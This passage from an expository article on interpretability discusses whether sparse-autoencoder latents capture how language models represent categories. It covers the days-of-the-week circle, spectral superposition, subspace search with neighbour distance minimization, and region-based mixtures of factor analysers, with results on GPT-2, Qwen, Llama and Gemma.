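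Individual neurons are an even worse guide. Bricken and colleagues give an example with four equally common, mutually exclusive values, each of which predicts a different next token. The model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on for only one value, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it is on for two, the loss is ln 2, or 0.69, so training favours a neuron that represents two values. A value can therefore lack its own neuron even without superposition, since this example has only one neuron and nothing overlaps with it.

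### What a list of directions leaves out

Some interpretability researchers argue that seven latents with accurate labels would still be an incomplete account of how a model represents the days. They imagine an ideal SAE that reconstructs every activation vector exactly, with descriptions good enough to predict when each latent is active and how strongly. Someone trying to build a replacement activation space from these descriptions alone would know that Monday and Tuesday each need a vector, but not where to put them, so they might choose random, nearly perpendicular vectors. The replacement would include every day, but the days would not be arranged in a circle. Engels and colleagues showed that later layers respond to a day's position on the circle, so those layers could not use the replacement in the same way.

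Providing the dictionary vectors as well would specify the positions, but a large table of numbers isn't an explanation, any more than the model's weights are. The proponents also point to two-dimensional maps of SAE latents, where latents with related meanings lie close together. If the placement of the vectors didn't matter, these maps should look random.

How much we learn from the values' positions depends on the shape they form. A regular simplex looks the same after any exchange of its corners, so once we know that seven values form one, we know everything about their arrangement. Seven values can go around a circle in 360 different orders (counting rotations and reflections as the same), and we can't tell from a list of directions which order the model uses. An irregular simplex is in between, because we can tell which values are similar from its side lengths but not from its number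 of dimensions.

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer et al., 2026) gives an idealised example in which the vectors for rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and those for heads and tails form a pair on a perpendicular axis. A method that extracts directions returns five vectors and loses this grouping. The paper recovers it with the matrix F = WWᵀ, where the columns of W are the five vectors. F doesn't depend on the order of the columns. It multiplies vectors in the triangle's plane by 3/2 and vectors on the pair's axis by 2, and the inverses of these factors are the dimensionalities ⅔ and ½.

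This separates the two groups because their factors differ. Two equal triangles in perpendicular planes would both have a factor of 3/2, so telling them apart would require the dot products between the vectors. Swapping rock and paper leaves the distances in an equilateral triangle unchanged, so they show only that there are three alternatives. They don't encode the rule that each object beats one other, although Ivanov and colleagues describe the triangle as encoding it.

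A defender of the list could reply that the arrangement follows from when the features are present. The list records when each latent is active, so it also shows how often latents are active together. Prieto and colleagues' results partly support this reply. They got the same circle when they applied principal component analysis to the data on which months appear in which passages, without using a network.

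But the same data can lead to different arrangements, so predicting the arrangement requires knowing how the network was trained as well as which features occur together. The researchers found distinct clusters of words with related meanings in their networks when the activation vector had 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions and returned when the researchers added weight decay. A network that keeps 10,000 words apart by giving each a vector of about length 1 has a total squared length of about 10,000. If it instead keeps only the 1,000 strongest patterns of co-occurrence, the total is 1,000. Weight decay therefore favours the second solution, in which related words share directions.

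A stronger version of the argument is that the latents may not be the model's own units. In a space where the distance between two sentences reflects only how different their meanings are, a sentence about a blue boat would lie near sentences about boats and near sentences about other blue things. A clustering method would find "boat" and "blue", even though nobody built the space from those features. SAEs might succeed on language models for the same reason. This has not been shown, and no one has yet proposed a general theory to replace superposition.

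### Searching for subspaces

One response is to look for whole subspaces instead of single vectors. Huang and Hahn do this without labels, using a method called neighbour distance minimization (NDM). NDM rotates the activation space and divides the rotated coordinates into blocks, which form perpendicular subspaces. It then adjusts the rotation so that, within each subspace, activation vectors lie as close as possible to their nearest neighbours.

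The triangle and pair example shows why this works. Each input combines one of the three values with one of the two. If a block contains exactly the triangle's plane, the points in it fall on three lines, so a close neighbour is easy to find. If a block mixes one axis of the triangle with the axis of the pair, the points spread over the whole plane and lie further apart. NDM chooses the block sizes by starting with many small blocks and merging any two that still carry a lot of information about each other.

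In the network with two groups of 20 features, NDM found the two subspaces almost perfectly. Huang and Hahn then applied NDM to GPT-2 small, where earlier research had identified some of the information that particular layers pass on, such as the previous token. They swapped one subspace at a time between prompts and measured how concentrated the effect was, on a scale from 0 (spread evenly over the subspaces) to almost 1 (all in one subspace). They consider values above 0.6 satisfactory.

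| Method | Average concentration over five tests |
|---|---|
| NDM | 0.71 |
| Groups of similar SAE latents | 0.56 |
| Principal components | 0.38 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |

NDM led on average, but in two of the five tests the groups of SAE latents concentrated the raw effect more. The averages also include versions of the effect adjusted for the size and variance of each subspace. NDM's result comes from the settings that did best on these tests.

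Huang and Hahn gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a false statement, that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and had it complete the same sentence again. The model could copy "Literature" or answer "Physics" from memory. When they replaced the activations in a 256-dimensional subspace with those from a prompt about an invented person, the model always copied, as if the fact were missing from its memory. A separate 64-dimensional subspace affected only the copying.

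These subspaces correspond to broad variables, such as the current token, the position in the text or the topic. They are too coarse to isolate the days of the week, because the search started from blocks of at least 32 dimensions and the class means for the days span at most six. GPT-2 small fits at most 24 perpendicular blocks of that size, so a category with few values has to share a block with other information. Huang and Hahn acknowledge this limitation and expect small categories such as sentiment to occupy much smaller subspaces.

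### Searching for regions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, give up the requirement that one set of directions serves the whole activation space. They use a mixture of factor analysers, a statistical model that divides the space into regions. Each region has its own centre μ and its own small subspace, and the model describes an activation vector in that region as

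x = μ + Wz + noise,

where the columns of W span the subspace and z holds the coordinates within it. A value of a category can then have a location instead of a direction. Within a region, the method identifies only the subspace, because rotating the columns of W gives an equally good model. It therefore doesn't single out any one direction there as meaningful.

The researchers trained mixtures with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on 100 million activation vectors each from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts. Others covered a theme such as film genres, with local directions that separated fantasy from detective stories. Larger themes spread over several regions. Of 670 regions compared with their three nearest neighbours, 61% shared a theme with at least one and 20% with all three. Happiness and surprise,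 for example, had separate regions in a wider neighbourhood of emotions.

To test whether the regions capture what the model uses, they swapped selected parts of the decomposition between prompts and checked whether the answer changed as intended. The table gives the accuracy in Gemma-2-2B, with distributed alignment search (DAS) for comparison.

| What the swap should change | SAE latents | Mixture | Mixture, centres only | DAS |
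|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7% | 85.7% | 86% | 84.2% |
| Language | 58.9% | 64.0% | 64% | 69.7% |
| Country | 56.1% | 60.0% | 59% | 67.7% |
| Position of a multiple-choice answer | 64.9% | 80.2% | 39% | 92.0% |

For continents, languages and countries, which are categories with discrete values, the centres alone are a set of locations that controlled the category as well as the full mixture did. The position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, however, depended on variation within regions. We can't infer from this experiment how many dimensions any of these categories has, because the researchers fixed every local subspace at ten dimensions.

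They also used the centres for steering, by moving the activation vector part of the way towards a centre. For SAE latents they used the standard method of adding a multiple of the latent's vector, with whichever sign worked better. A language model scored the resulting text for fluency and for whether it expressed the intended concept. In Gemma, the median score for the centres was about twice that for the latents. In Llama it was about a third higher, except at layer 8. Increasing the number of regions did not consistently improve the results. Two methods that start from a named concept, prompting and a direction trained for steering, did better than the centres.
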